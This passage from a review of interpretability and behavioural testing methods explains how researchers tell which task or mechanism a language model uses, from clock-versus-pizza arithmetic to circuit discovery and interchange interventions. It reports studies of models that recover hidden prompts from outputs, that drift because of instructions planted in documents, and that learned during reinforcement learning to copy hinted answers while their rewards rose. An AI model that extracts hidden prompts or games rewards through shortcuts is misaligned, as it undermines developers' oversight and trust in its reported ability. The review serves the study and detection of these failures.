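The clock algorithm handles all three sums equally well. The pizza algorithm gives a less decisive result for 10 + 3 and can't do 8 + 2, because 8 and 2 are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The centre is also the midpoint of 7 and 1, which have a different sum, so it doesn't identify the answer. With 59 hours, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs are still hard. The networks use several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair that is hard on one circle can be easier on another. The accuracy of the study's main pizza network fell from 100% to 32.8% when the researchers removed all but one of its circles.

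Zhong and colleagues identified the algorithms from these differences in the scores. After they isolated single circles in that network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its outputs, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. They also measured the effect of the distance between the two numbers on the score of the right answer, using a scale from 0 to 1 on which higher values mean less dependence on distance. The pizza network's value was 0.17 and a clock network's was 0.85. Which algorithm a network learned depended on its width and on how much of the attention mechanism the researchers left active. The effect of attention fits the theory, because attention lets a network multiply. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6% to 12% of the networks with two to four layers. The researchers left the other algorithms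 for future study.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute that clock and pizza networks are really different. They studied whole groups of neurons together in two of Zhong and colleagues' own networks, one of each kind. Just before the neurons' activation function, both networks had the disc of midpoints that defines the pizza. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern. The researchers also proved that, under assumptions their networks appeared to satisfy, neurons of the type usually found in the first layer can't produce the clock's representation. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), by an overlapping group, describes both kinds of network as carrying out one abstract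 algorithm "despite their low level differences".

This seriously challenges the claim that Zhong and colleagues' two main networks use different algorithms. Mathematically, a correct sum is still compatible with either algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found a third arrangement, in which networks that receive the two numbers side by side, without adding them first, represent them on a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut). They count this as another version of the same mechanism because the pizza disc is a flattened torus. Whether two networks share a mechanism therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is, and Marr's algorithmic level may itself have several levels.

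### One label, several circuits

A single model can also use different mechanisms for different examples of what people call one task. The standard way of finding circuits can't reveal this, because it returns one circuit however many mechanisms the examples use. Researchers choose a task, collect examples, score every connection in the model for its effect on each example, average the scores, and keep the top connections as the circuit.

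Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when the examples clearly don't belong together. Two of their tasks were simple addition and entity binding, in which a prompt might say that the medicine is in box D and the rose is in box C, then ask what box D contains. They found a circuit for each task and a third for an equal mixture of the two, keeping the top 5% of connections in each case. They measured faithfulness by how far the model favoured the right answer over wrong ones, and switched components off by replacing their outputs with those from an altered prompt. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

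| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The arithmetic circuit did worse than no circuit at all on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit was nearly useless for arithmetic. But the circuit from the mixture of the two tasks did at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. It was largely a combination of the two circuits. About 28% of its connections were in both single-task circuits, 15% were only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% were only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% were in neither. Adding numbers and saying what is in a box are clearly different tasks, but a researcher who knew only the faithfulness scores would have no reason to suspect that the circuit combined two mechanisms.

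The researchers then looked for the same problem within tasks. Besides addition and entity binding, they used sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated series of words, and indirect object identification, where it continues a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They wrote 32 variants of the four tasks, changing the wording, the difficulty or the kind of names. For each pair of comparable variants, they found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the other. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it was less faithful on the other variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than random variation could explain.

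| Task | Pairs where both circuits transferred | Only one transferred | Neither transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In more than two thirds of the 136 pairs, neither circuit could stand in for the other. In one case from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the prompt listed eight objects in boxes. A circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

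The 86 one-way pairs are weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than the total suggests, because one mechanism may contain the other, as Rai and colleagues point out. For example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but a circuit for adding two didn't work for three. We would expect this if the model adds three numbers by doing what it does for two and something extra. The seven pairs where neither circuit transferred are harder to explain this way. The results also depend heavily on entity binding, which supplied 101 of the 136 pairs, while addition supplied only five, all from one model.

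A circuit specifies which parts of a model matter, but not what procedure they follow. A model could use different sets of connections for the first and eighth boxes but look up the object in the same way. Rai and colleagues cite a study of models that handle both images and text, in which the circuits for the two kinds of input were largely separate but did similar things.

The researchers propose sorting the examples before looking for circuits. They group examples whose connection scores have similar patterns, then find one circuit per group. The method separated examples of different tasks perfectly. On the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, it mostly put the two variants into different groups, and for four of those pairs the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants. On the other pairs, it wasn't consistently better than sorting at random. The researchers also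 had to specify the number of variants in these single-task tests, and they treat the groups as hypotheses.

A researcher's task label needn't match any unit of computation in the model. "Entity binding" may cover several mechanisms, and a high faithfulness score can't rule this out, since a single circuit covering two unrelated tasks scores just as well. "Arithmetic" also covers different mechanisms. Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, and even within subtraction, different problems depend on different heuristics. Similarly, averaging over many prompts to get a function vector doesn't show that the model processes them all the same way.

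### When the mechanism matters

Which mechanism a model uses makes no difference to someone who only wants correct answers, as long as the model is right on every input that matters and nobody changes or damages it. For example, a clock network and a pizza network that both get all 3,481 possible sums right are equally good for doing those sums.

For most tasks, though, some inputs remain untested, and the mechanism is useful evidence about those. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, describes models that learned to do chains of arithmetic by treating the order of operations as irrelevant. This worked on problems that followed a fixed template, but accuracy fell sharply when researchers shuffled the order of the statements. A tester who knew about the shortcut would have known to shuffle them. In principle, the tester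 could also have found the failure by trying enough varied problems, so here the mechanism is mainly evidence about which function the model computes.

Two models that give the same answer to every input can still respond differently to the same internal edit. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model could first identify Texas and then recall its capital, or go straight from "Dallas" to "Austin". Anthropic found that Claude at least partly uses the intermediate step, since replacing its internal representation of Texas with one of California changed the answer to "Sacramento". In a model with only the direct link, the same replacement would not change the answer. Pan, Liang and colleagues report in their survey that this is a practical problem. When engineers change a fact inside a model but its answers to questions that build on that fact stay the same, the cause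 is often "shortcut neurons" that connect the start of the question directly to the answer.

An edit can also change answers it was not meant to change. If a model does arithmetic with a bag of heuristics, strengthening the neuron for answers between 150 and 180 might correct 226 − 68 but would also push nearby subtractions toward wrong answers in that range. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that improving arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training or architecture rather than adjusting a finished model.

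The errors a damaged network makes also depend on its mechanism. When Zhong and colleagues left each network with a single circle, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for pairs of numbers at certain distances from each other, but the clock network's accuracy didn't depend on distance. Both networks had perfect accuracy before the damage, so their scores didn't reveal this difference. To predict a damaged network's errors, an engineer would need to know how it added. Asking the model may not help, at least if it is like Claude 3.5 Haiku, which explained its addition as carrying the 1. That explanation would lead the engineer to check sums that involve carrying, but a fault in the path that estimates the size of the answer could also affect sums that don't.

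## Checking the task from outputs alone

Most people who use a language model see only its outputs. They can still test which task it is doing by inferring the instruction from an output, or by choosing inputs for which the possible tasks require different answers.

### Reading the instruction back

Someone who sees only a model's answer can't always work out what the prompt asked for. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of seeing the output "Bogota" and guessing that the prompt asked for the capital of Colombia. The guess is reasonable, but the prompt could instead have asked for Colombia's largest city, which is also Bogotá.

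There is an upper limit on how much an answer can reveal:

I(task; answer) = H(answer) − H(answer | task) ≤ H(answer)

H(answer) is an observer's uncertainty about the answer before seeing it, in bits. H(answer | task) is the uncertainty that would remain if the observer knew the task. The difference is how much the answer reveals about the task, and it can't exceed H(answer) because H(answer | task) can't be negative. With m possible answers, H(answer) is at most log₂ m. A yes/no answer therefore carries at most one bit, which is just enough to decide between two equally likely tasks. A single token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits.

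Most answers provide much less information than the limit. If "capital" and "largest city" are equally likely, then with the hypothetical probabilities used earlier, the answer for Australia gives about 0.7 bits on average and the answer for Japan gives none.

The limit is far higher for an observer who can see the probability of every possible next token, because a list of thousands of numbers can vary in many more ways than one token. After the Tokyo prompt, "Tokyo" would probably be the most likely token under either task, so that answer alone would not distinguish them. But a model that leans towards capitals might give some extra probability to Kyoto, a former capital, while one that leans towards large cities might give it to Yokohama.

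Morris and colleagues checked that these probabilities contain traces of earlier text. In 100 passages from Wikipedia, they replaced one word in the first sentence with a synonym and compared the next-token probabilities at later points. The differences in probability faded with distance for the most likely tokens, but small differences remained for unlikely tokens.

They then trained a second model to reconstruct prompts from these probabilities. Given one next-token distribution per prompt from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, it reconstructed 23.4% of unseen prompts word for word. A similar model trained on the text of Llama's replies reconstructed none exactly.

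Some reconstructions were close to the original prompt but still wrong. One prompt was about whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year he published *Of Mice and Men*. Its reconstruction was about whether J. D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye* won a Pulitzer in the year it came out, which keeps the form of the question but changes the author, book and prize. Another prompt was about how workplace policies affect unconscious bias, and its reconstruction was about how unconscious bias affects workplace policies. That reconstruction keeps most of the words but describes a different task, because it reverses cause and effect.

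Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used the probabilities from many output tokens to recover prompts. On a set of coding prompts to Llama 2 Chat, this raised exact recovery from 17%, the best previous result, to 60%. With only the first token's probabilities, their method recovered 3.2% of the same prompts. They attribute the benefit of later tokens to models repeating or paraphrasing parts of a prompt as they answer it. In one case, the word "afraid" in a prompt became recoverable once the output contained "fear".

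The previous best result on those coding prompts came from a method that uses only text, so text can be enough to recover a prompt if there is plenty of it. The new method's 60% was its best result on a chat model. It recovered 13% of a set of conversational prompts to Llama 2 Chat, and 22% of the coding prompts when the target was Llama 3 Instruct. Recovery was much worse for system messages, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything.

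Short outputs are a more basic problem. In *Reverse Prompt Engineering*, Li and Klabjan (2024) had GPT-3.5 reconstruct prompts from five text outputs. One hidden instruction was to draw any object the user named, using only keyboard characters and without explanation. All five outputs were the same picture of a cat. The reconstructed prompt was a request for that picture, which fits all the outputs but misses the general task.

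A longer output can mislead in a different way, because some of its details may not come from the request. When GPT-3.5 reconstructed a prompt about start-up ideas from a single answer, it included customer service and data analytics, which were in the answer but not in the original prompt. When it had five answers to compare, it left those details out.

Even perfect recovery shows only that the output depends on the wording of the prompt. A model that only repeated its prompt would make recovery easy without doing the task, and Nazir and colleagues found that Llama 2 without chat training often repeats its prompts. The reconstructing model also fills gaps with likely details. In the Salinger question, it supplied the correct year of publication for a novel that the original prompt never mentioned. So if it reconstructed "name the capital" from "Tokyo", the reconstruction might only reflect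 that people ask for capitals more often than for largest cities.

Recovering the prompt also does not help when the prompt is ambiguous. A perfect reconstruction of the Tokyo prompt would contain the same two country–city pairs, but the observer still would not know which task the model inferred from them.

### Choosing inputs on which the tasks disagree

A tester who can choose the inputs has a more direct method:

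1. List the tasks that would explain the answers so far.
2. Find diagnostic inputs, on which those tasks require different answers.
3. Keep difficulty constant, by checking that the model could give the right answer under each task and that the diagnostic inputs aren't harder than the others for some unrelated reason.

The table applies the second step to three candidate tasks. The entries for the most-mentioned city are guesses, which a tester would have to check against a large collection of text. The last column shows how much information one answer gives about the task, assuming the three tasks are equally likely and the model never makes a mistake.

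| Input | Capital | Largest city | Most-mentioned city | Information about the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Tokyo | Tokyo | Tokyo | 0 bits |
| Australia | Canberra | Sydney | Sydney | 0.92 bits |
| Scotland | Edinburgh | Glasgow | Edinburgh | 0.92 bits |
| Brazil | Brasília | São Paulo | Rio de Janeiro | 1.58 bits |

The answer for Australia can confirm or rule out "capital", but it can't separate the other two tasks. Scotland separates "largest city" from the other two. A single answer for Brazil could identify the task, although a tester would want several such countries in case the model makes a mistake. Each country should go into a fresh copy of the prompt, because a list that already contains "Australia: Canberra" would reveal which task was meant.

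For the third step, the tester can ask the same model separate, unambiguous questions about Brazil's capital and its largest city. If it gets both right, a missing fact is unlikely to explain an answer of "São Paulo" to the ambiguous prompt. Countries like Japan, where the capital is also the largest city, are useful as a control. If the model also gets those wrong, the problem is probably the format of the test.

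### Changing the rules of a familiar task

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to test whether models had general procedures for familiar tasks or only procedures that worked under the usual rules. The paper treated a task as a function f of an input x under background conditions w, such as the number base in addition. A general procedure for f should still work when the prompt changes w.

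In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, and the number after 8 is written 10. The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9. The two bases give different answers only when some column adds up to nine or more. The sum 12 + 13 is 25 in both, so it can't show which base a model is using.

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on 11 tasks and on variants of them. The variants included arithmetic in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, Python with list items numbered from one instead of zero, chess with the knights and bishops swapped, and chords for a guitar with altered tuning. The models usually did better than chance on the variants, but substantially and consistently worse than on the usual versions. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes fell from nearly perfect on the usual version to nearly zero on a variant.

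A prompt that specifies base 9 sets a different task, so a model's mistakes on it don't show that the model was doing something other than base-10 addition on ordinary sums, but they are evidence about its mechanism. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has a lookup feature that favours answers ending in 5 when the numbers end in 6 and 9. A feature like that would give the wrong last digit in base 11, where 6 + 9 is 14.

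The models may still have been doing more than reciting. GPT-4 tended to do better on the variant in cases where it did better on the usual version, and models that were stronger on a usual version tended to be stronger on its variant. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign of some transferable skill, and conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

In one cipher test, McCoy and colleagues kept the rules the same and changed only the answer. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. A system that was decoding the message but often got letters wrong, and then filled in plausible wording, would show the same pattern, so this result doesn't show that GPT-4 was performing the wrong task.

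All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures aren't a guide to how often current models fail. Researchers have since tested newer models for the same kind of dependence.

### Replacing the facts

When a model answers questions about a document on a famous subject, it could be reading the document or relying on facts it memorised in training. If the document is accurate, both usually lead to the same answer. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) distinguished between them by replacing the facts in the document.

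They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles and wrote 12 questions about each. They made ten fictitious versions of every document, with invented names, dates and numbers. Rules kept each version coherent by requiring, for example, that the numbers of dead and injured still add up to the total casualties and that events stay in order. The rest of the wording and the steps needed to answer each question stayed the same.

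The researchers tested nine models, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a frontier model released in 2026. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the facts, every model did significantly worse with the fictitious documents, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points on average. The largest drops were mostly on questions that required inferences other than arithmetic or working with dates.

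When the correct answer stayed the same in both versions, only three of the nine models did significantly worse. These questions are a weaker test, because a memorised answer would still be correct.

A small fall in accuracy can be a large relative increase in errors. Over all the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.7% with real facts to 92.3% with fictitious ones, so its error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%. More reasoning doesn't seem to fix the problem. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with adjustable reasoning effort, had a gap of 3.1 points at low effort and about 4.4 points at medium and high effort, though the differences between these gaps weren't statistically significant.

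Tighidet and colleagues conclude that familiarity helps the models reason but that direct recall isn't the main cause of their errors. If the models had ignored the fictitious document and given the real-world answer, their mistakes should match the original facts. Only 1.0% to 3.2% of their wrong answers to the reasoning questions did.

That conclusion is well supported for whole answers, but memory could still interfere with single steps. If a model remembered the real date of a launch and subtracted a fictitious date from it, the result would match neither the real answer nor the fictitious one. The test also removes names that might prompt recall. A model could rely on memory when a document mentions Apollo and read more carefully when the document describes an invented programme. Its mistakes about the invented programme would then be weak evidence of how it got the Apollo questions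 right.

Partly fictitious documents are a better test of this, because they keep some familiar names while changing other facts. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced facts rose towards half, then partly recovered as the documents became fully fictitious. The researchers attribute the dip to conflict between what the models had memorised about the familiar names and what the documents stated. This suggests that memory interferes more when familiar names remain to trigger it.

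### Finding where a preference comes from

A tester who can see a model's probabilities can look beyond which answer it prefers, to the words responsible for the preference. Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, did this with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(wᵢ | earlier tokens))

In the formula for perplexity, N is the number of tokens. A lower perplexity means that the text was more predictable to the model. The test used pairs of sentences that differ only in the few words that decide which label is correct, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". Each pair appeared in two prompts, one with the sentences labelled correctly and one with the labels swapped. A model scored a point if the correctly labelled prompt had the lower perplexity.

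The researchers then measured how much of the difference fell on the deciding words. If a model prefers the correct labels because it tracks the grammar, most of the difference should be at "herself" and "himself". In four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, accuracy didn't correlate with this share. On agreement and sentence ambiguity, the models could be highly accurate without the expected concentration on the deciding words. A second measure, which takes account of direction and sentence length, gave a more mixed result. The deciding words accounted for at most half of the shift on the two grammar tasks, but sometimes for all of it on ambiguity.

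Prins and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that models rely on cues other than the expected ones. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because a surprising word should also change what a model expects afterwards, including whether the sentence is about to end. Some of the shift would appear at later tokens even if the model had used exactly the expected cue.

In a control test with lists of nonsense words, most of the perplexity difference came from the one real word, as it should have. But accuracy dropped when the researchers reversed the order of the two lists, so a model can respond to the right word and still favour the wrong label.

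### Taking away a hint

A model may give a correct answer by copying it from the prompt instead of solving the problem. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) added the line "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is", followed by the correct answer, to hard mathematics problems and questions about code. If a model was right with the hint but wrong without it, they counted its reasoning as a shortcut.

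They also used a subtler hint, training models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems where each question's number was also its answer. During training, the models' rewards rose and their correct answers looked like progress in mathematics, but their performance fell when the researchers removed the hint or made it misleading.

A single comparison can misclassify a response in either direction. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem and the hint has no effect, it will still be right with the hint and wrong without it a quarter of the time. Running each version many times gives a better estimate of the effect:

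effect of the hint = P(correct | hint) − P(correct | no hint)

A model that can solve a problem might still copy the answer from a hint whenever one is available. Removing the hint would then leave its answer unchanged and would not reveal the copying. A wrong hint is a better test, because copying and solving lead to different answers.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs of a shortcut without removing anything. They made the model begin its final answer after each step of its written reasoning and measured how concentrated its next-token probabilities were. In the shortcut cases, the model tended to settle on an answer early. This measure ranked a random shortcut case above a random case of genuine reasoning with a probability between 0.64 and 0.95, depending on the model and the kind of hint, where 0.5 would be chance.

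An early answer doesn't prove that a model took a shortcut, though. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, cut off models' written reasoning at different points and asked for an answer. With no written reasoning, accuracy on grade-school mathematics was around 20% in several widely used languages. On competition problems, models rarely had the right answer early. Early confidence is therefore more reason to suspect a shortcut when a problem is too hard for the model to solve without written reasoning.

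### Difficulty or a different task?

The main objection to diagnostic inputs is that a model may fail on a variant because the variant is harder or less familiar. Wu and colleagues raise this objection to their own arithmetic test, where base 11 might be harder than base 10 because it has an extra digit, and base 9 might be harder because its sums are longer on average.

All the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. Familiarity explains this pattern better than the number of digits does, because base 16 has more digits than base 11, and sums in base 8 are longer than in base 9. But a person who has rarely used base 9 would make mistakes too, and those mistakes wouldn't show that the person had never been adding.

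One control is to check whether the model has understood the new rule. Wu and colleagues asked models which number comes next in base 9, where 18 is followed by 20. GPT-4 usually did well on such checks across the tasks, so ignoring the instruction can't explain most of its errors.

Worked examples provide another control, because they should help if unfamiliarity is the whole problem. In two-digit addition, up to 16 examples narrowed the gap, but a substantial gap remained in bases 9, 11 and 16, and the improvement was levelling off.

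A tester can also choose variants that are easier than the original. The altered riddles were easier for people, so difficulty can't explain why the models did worse on them.

The most informative control is to predict which wrong answer a model would give if it were performing a different task. A fall in accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model did a different task or made mistakes on the intended one. If a model treats a base-9 sum as base 10, it should answer 89 to 27 + 62. If it understands the task but makes arithmetic errors, its wrong answers should be more varied. On the altered riddles, most errors did come from looking for a trick. In MemoReason, the predicted wrong answer was rare, which is evidence against wholesale recall.

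Even with these controls, a tester can't fully match the difficulty of two versions of a task without knowing something about how the model does it. Wu and colleagues asked models for a particular note in a well-known melody, sometimes in an unusual key. A musician who remembers the melody in its original key has to recall the note and then transpose it, while one who remembers it as a pattern of steps in a scale can apply that pattern in any key. The unusual key adds a step only for the first musician. If a model does worse in that key, the extra step may explain the failure, but needing the step may itself be a sign that the model is tied to the original key.

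Success on a variant can also mislead. Wu and colleagues can't be sure how often their variants appeared in the models' training data, so a model may have learned some of them separately instead of adapting a general procedure.

If two mechanisms give the same answer to every input, someone who sees only the answers cannot tell them apart, whichever inputs they try. For example, the clock and pizza networks produce different scores, but that difference disappears when each network outputs only its top choice.

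## Checking the task by intervening on internals

A probe that identifies the task from a model's activations shows only that the information is present. Changing the activations tests whether the model uses that information.

Finding information in a model's activations is, alone, weak evidence that the model uses it. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) assume that no layer of a network loses information about the input, and argue that this is close to true in practice. If so, a flexible enough probe could read from the activations anything that follows from the prompt, including whether "Australia" has an odd number of letters. That wouldn't mean a model naming the capital of Australia was counting letters. Researchers therefore often use simple probes, or compare a probe to one trained on random labels, as Kwon did. According to Sutter and colleagues,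 researchers have never agreed on how complex a probe should be.

A probe can still be useful for detecting a behavior even if the signal it reads doesn't cause that behavior. In 2024, Abdelnabi and colleagues used activations to detect task drift, where a model strays from the task its user assigned, for example because a document it is reading contains other instructions. But if the signal isn't part of what causes the drift, there is less reason to expect the probe to keep working on new kinds of documents.

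*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) gives an example of information that is easy to read from a model's activations but that the model can do without. GPT-2 small, an old model with 124 million parameters, had to supply the missing name in indirect object identification, the task with Mary, John and the drink. Munigety broke the model's activations down into features and found some that responded strongly to one particular name. The right name's score led the wrong one's by 3.73 on average, and removing one of these features cut that lead by about 0.7. With fifteen of them removed at once, the model still got 98% of the prompts right. By contrast, patching the output of a single attention head restored the model's whole preference for the right name in altered prompts. The features that responded most selectively to a name tended to have weaker effects on the answer. This is a single-author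 preprint about one small model, so it doesn't show how common such features are.

### Swapping one variable at a time

Removing a feature can show that an answer depends on it, but not what the feature contributes. An *interchange intervention* is a more specific form of activation patching that tests whether the patched model gives the new answer that a proposed algorithm predicts.

The theory behind it is *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. For the city questions, the test would go as follows:

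1. Propose an algorithm. Here, one variable holds the task ("capital" or "largest city"), another holds the country, and a final step looks up the city.
2. Align each variable with a part of the network, such as a few directions in the activation at one layer and token.
3. Run the model on two prompts, a base and a source, and record the activations.
4. Run the base prompt again, but replace the part aligned with one variable with its value from the source run.
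5. Make the same swap in the algorithm and compare its answer to the model's.
6. Repeat this for many pairs of prompts and count how often the answers match.

In the version that Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, describe, step 4 is:

h(new) = h(base) + P × [h(source) − h(base)]

Here h is an activation, and P keeps only the directions aligned with the variable. The score from step 6 is the *interchange intervention accuracy*:

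IIA = swaps that give the predicted answer / all swaps

| Base prompt | Source prompt | Variable swapped | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | Largest city of Turkey | Task | Sydney |
| Capital of Australia | Largest city of Turkey | Country | Ankara |
| Capital of Australia | Largest city of Turkey | Both | Istanbul |
| Capital of Japan | Largest city of Turkey | Task | Tokyo |

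Sydney and Ankara are the most informative predictions because neither is the right answer to either prompt. If the swap only copied the source's answer, the model would say "Istanbul". Swapping both variables is a weaker test, because copying the answer would also produce "Istanbul". The Japan swap is weaker still, since the right answer is "Tokyo" both before and after the swap. If half the pairs were like that one, a swap that did nothing would have an IIA of 50%. Interventions therefore need diagnostic inputs as much as output tests do.

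Researchers rarely know in advance which directions to swap. Distributed alignment search finds them by training P to make the swaps produce the predicted answers as often as possible. Researchers then have to measure IIA on pairs not used in training.

Once researchers had located the task variable, they could use it to find out which task the model inferred from "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". They would take the variable's value from that prompt and insert it into a clear request for Australia's largest city. If the answer changed from "Sydney" to "Canberra", that would be good evidence that the model had inferred "capital". If the answer stayed "Sydney", the model might have inferred "largest city", or the swap might have had no effect. Inserting the same value into a request for Australia's capital would help distinguish these cases, because "largest city" should change "Canberra"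 to "Sydney". If neither answer changed, the model might not have settled on either task, or it might represent the task elsewhere when the prompt contains only examples. The researchers would need to check the alignment on lists of examples as well as on questions. They could reasonably look for the variable in Yang and colleagues' lexical task heads, which both kinds of prompt activate.

### Predicting which answers will be right

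An algorithm that accurately describes a model should also help predict what the model does with unfamiliar prompts. Huang and colleagues tested this on five tasks, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one task, PriceTag, the model is asked whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The proposed algorithm compares the price with each bound and answers yes if the price passes both tests.

The researchers located the variables using ordinary prompts. They then changed something that shouldn't matter, such as the currency format, and tried to predict which of the model's answers would be right. Their best method, *counterfactual simulation*, takes a variable's value from the new prompt, inserts it into old prompts that the model answered correctly, and checks whether the answers change as the algorithm predicts. If they do, the model is probably handling the new prompt the same way it handles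 ordinary ones. The method doesn't require knowing the right answer to the new prompt.

The table compares this method with the model's confidence and with a linear probe trained at the last token of the prompt to tell right answers from wrong ones. Each number is the probability that a method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. The other two tasks are choosing the right name, as in Munigety's experiment, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

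| Prompts | Model's confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, ordinary | 0.793 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| PriceTag, different currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Choosing a name, ordinary | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| Choosing a name, names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| MMLU, ordinary | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 |
| MMLU, distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

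The probe did best on ordinary PriceTag prompts, but it was not much better than chance when the currency format changed. It had presumably relied on features that correlated with correct answers in the ordinary prompts but didn't help produce them. Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten altered settings, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods.

The method depends on knowing a lot about the task. Its score of 0.856 on PriceTag required a rule for picking the answer out of the model's reply, and a version that used only the first few tokens scored 0.624. For MMLU, the researchers had no algorithm for answering questions on law or algebra, so they relied on the multiple-choice format that the questions share. Even swaps that worked nearly perfectly didn't always help predict whether an answer was right. Some early-layer variables had a high IIA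 but were poor predictors, probably because the model computes them easily even when it makes a mistake later.

### Predicting a rule without finding its cause

Huang and colleagues' results suggest that the features that cause the answer are the best for prediction. But Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* that a feature can predict a model's rule without helping the model apply it.

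They trained 270 small transformers to classify sequences of brackets as true or false. Two rules fit all the training data. The equal-count rule requires as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nested rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point in the sequence. Every training sequence satisfied both rules or neither, so the training data couldn't distinguish the rules, just as Japan couldn't in the city example. The diagnostic sequences, such as ")(", had equal numbers of each bracket but broke the nested rule.

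All the models got at least 99% right on sequences like those in training, but their answers differed on the diagnostic ones. Some followed the equal-count rule and others mostly followed the nested one. Eighteen of the one-layer models used only the first bracket to answer the diagnostic sequences. They can't have been using that shortcut on ordinary sequences, because it gives many wrong answers there.

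Using only ordinary sequences, the researchers then searched each model for attention heads whose attention at the final token separated positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from other positions. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nested rule on the diagnostic sequences. The search missed many of the models that mostly followed the rule, since only 68% of them had such a head.

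In a stricter test, on models that hadn't been used to develop the predictor, ranking by the presence of a head put a nested model above another model 85% of the time. Ranking by training settings, such as the number of layers, did better, at 95%. But for combinations of settings that were new to the predictor, ranking by settings was right only 54% of the time, compared with 73% for ranking by heads. Looking inside a model is therefore most useful when there is no record of how similar models turned out.

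To test whether the heads caused the behaviour, Li and colleagues forced all the heads in a model to spread their attention evenly. The effect depended on the type of head:

- *Violation-detecting heads* always attend more to the positions that break the nested rule. Models with these heads followed the rule less after the intervention, as expected.
- *Sign-matching heads* attend to positions that break the rule only if the final position breaks it too, and otherwise to the rest. Models with these heads followed the nested rule *more* after the intervention, so the heads had been working against the rule that they were a sign of.

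The second result is less paradoxical than it seems, because here the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on the diagnostic sequences. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ordinary sequences behaved differently on the diagnostic ones. When they instead classified heads by their behaviour on ordinary sequences, as they had when making predictions, the intervention tended to make models with either type of head follow the nested rule less.

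A second experiment gives a simpler example of a component that predicts a model's behavior without appearing to cause it. The experiment covered 79 models that turn statements into questions. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a model that moves the main verb's auxiliary begins the question with "Does", while one that moves the first auxiliary begins it with "Doesn't". Of the models that followed the main-verb rule, 85% had an attention head that attended to the main auxiliary in ordinary sentences, and 76% of the models with such a head followed the rule. But disabling these heads changed the models' use of the rule by less than one percentage point on average.

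That doesn't prove the heads were irrelevant, because other components may have compensated. Whether a part of the network seems necessary can also depend on the test. In the bracket models, evening out attention lowered accuracy on ordinary sequences by only 0.6% on average, but had substantial effects on the diagnostic ones.

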